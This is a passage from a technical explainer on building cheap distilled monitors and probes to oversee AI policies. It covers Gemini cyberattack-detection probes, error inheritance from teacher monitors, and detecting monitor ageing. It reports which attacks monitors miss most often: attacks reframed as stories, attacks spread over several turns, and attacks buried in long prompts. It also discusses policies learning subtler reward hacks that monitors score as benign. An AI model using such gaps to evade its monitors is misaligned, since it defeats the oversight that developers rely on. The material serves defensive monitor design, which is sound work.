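Distillation can reduce the cost much further if the student reads activations that the policy has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. For part of the training data, cybersecurity experts labelled short attacks and harmless requests that resemble them. The work informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted but not trained for the task.

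| Measure | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Its overall error is close to Flash's, but that measure weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe's training included no long prompts, jailbreaks or attacks rewritten as stories. It handled long prompts and jailbreaks better than Flash did, but missed twice as many of the attacks rewritten as stories. A developer therefore can't assume that a student will fail on every unfamiliar kind of input, or that a student with a low average error will handle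 them all.

A simple probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because a few harmful words hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe instead takes the highest average from any window of ten tokens. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues also had the probe send cases with middling scores to Flash. Sending 8% of cases this way gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. This arrangement can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because the case is never sent to Flash. The probes were applied to requests, so the results don't show how well similar probes would work on a policy's outputs.

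### How a student inherits mistakes

A student that closely matches its teacher will also reproduce the teacher's systematic errors, a problem that *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) describes for both squared-error and cross-entropy losses. Distillation can also make errors worse. On Zhou and colleagues' test of bias towards longer replies, GPT-4o chose correctly 44.1% of the time and its best student only 17.7%. Qwen3-14B scored 47.1% and its student 29.4%. A policy trained against either student would have a stronger incentive to write long replies than one trained against the teacher.

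Removing suspicious examples from the training data may not stop a student from inheriting its teacher's flaws. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a teacher's willingness to accept harm can pass to a student through data that contains no harmful requests or refusals. A developer therefore needs good reason to trust the teacher, in addition to inspecting its labels.

For a monitor that writes out its judgements, what it inherits from its teacher also depends on who wrote the text it learns from. In offline distillation, the student imitates text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, compared these approaches on a task in which models score eight items. They trained teachers to leave out the last item about a fifth of the time, a mistake the students almost never made.

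Students that imitated the teachers' text picked up the mistake at about the teachers' rate. With on-policy distillation, the result depended on how the student learned from its teacher. Forward KL trains the student towards the teacher's choice at each point in the student's text, and raised the error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points in 42 steps. Reverse KL rewards or penalises the token the student actually chose, and raised it by less than 0.05 points. If the teacher makes the mistake with probability $q$ and the student with probability $p$, the student's log-odds of making it move at rates proportional to

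$$2(q-p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

for forward and reverse KL respectively. With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.0007$, these come to 0.4 and 0.008. The factor $p$ means that a student learns little about choices it rarely makes. The formula correctly predicts which method spreads the mistake, though not how fast.

In some cases, reverse KL only delayed the problem. Three of eight Qwen3 students adopted the mistake within 210 steps, and students that already made it in as few as 0.11% of samples adopted it within 42 steps. The factor $p$ should also slow the student's learning of good judgements that it rarely makes, such as naming a kind of hack it has never named before. A developer could teach these judgements from the teacher's own text first, then switch to reverse KL.

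### Testing for blind spots and ageing

As in a chain of overseers, the labels for testing a student must not come from its teacher. Suppose hidden tests or careful human review find 200 bad outputs. The teacher misses 30 of them and the student misses 50, including 27 that the teacher also misses. More labels from the teacher could help with the 23 that only the student misses, but the other 27 need labels from another source. If the monitor writes out its judgements, the developer should also sample it several times on each output during testing. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3 students could appear free of a mistake inherited from their teacher when they always chose the most likely token, but still made it when sampled.

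A distilled monitor can start to age even if every old label remains correct. According to *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), a student keeps its teacher's decision when the gap between their scores is smaller than the gap between the teacher's score and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the teacher scores an output at 0.9, a student that is off by 0.1 still reaches the same verdict. But if a new policy writes subtler hacks that the teacher scores at 0.55, the same error can reverse the verdict. The student's errors can also grow, because students often lose accuracy on data unlike their training set (*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, 2026).

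For probes, changes in the policy's activations are an added problem. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes distilled from a safety classifier had an average AUC of about 0.78 on a different safety dataset. Performance dropped further when the monitored model changed too.

To detect ageing, the developer can run both student and teacher on a labelled set of old outputs and on the fresh sample from each regular audit:

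| Result on new outputs | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student's recall falls | The student has aged | Have the teacher label new outputs and retrain the student |
| The teacher's recall falls too | The policy has found something the teacher can't recognise | Improve the teacher before relabelling |
| Recall holds but false alarms rise | Scores have shifted | Reset the threshold |

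Between these audits, comparing the student with the teacher gives a warning of problems and takes fewer resources than an audit. The developer should measure agreement separately on the outputs that the teacher flags. When bad outputs are rare, overall agreement, like accuracy, can be high even if the student misses most of what the teacher flags.

The teacher can keep the student current by labelling a small share of the outputs. Labelling five of the 256 outputs at each step of a 400-step run takes 2,000 judgements, about 2% of the total. If the student costs 3% as much as the teacher, monitoring and relabelling together cost about 5% as much as running the teacher on every output. Some of the five should be random, because choosing only outputs that the student finds uncertain would miss its confident mistakes. The developer should relabel more often when disagreement rises, and recheck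 a probe whenever the policy's weights change substantially. Until the student has caught up, the developer can use a stricter threshold, as *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does when it detects drift or meets an unfamiliar kind of input.
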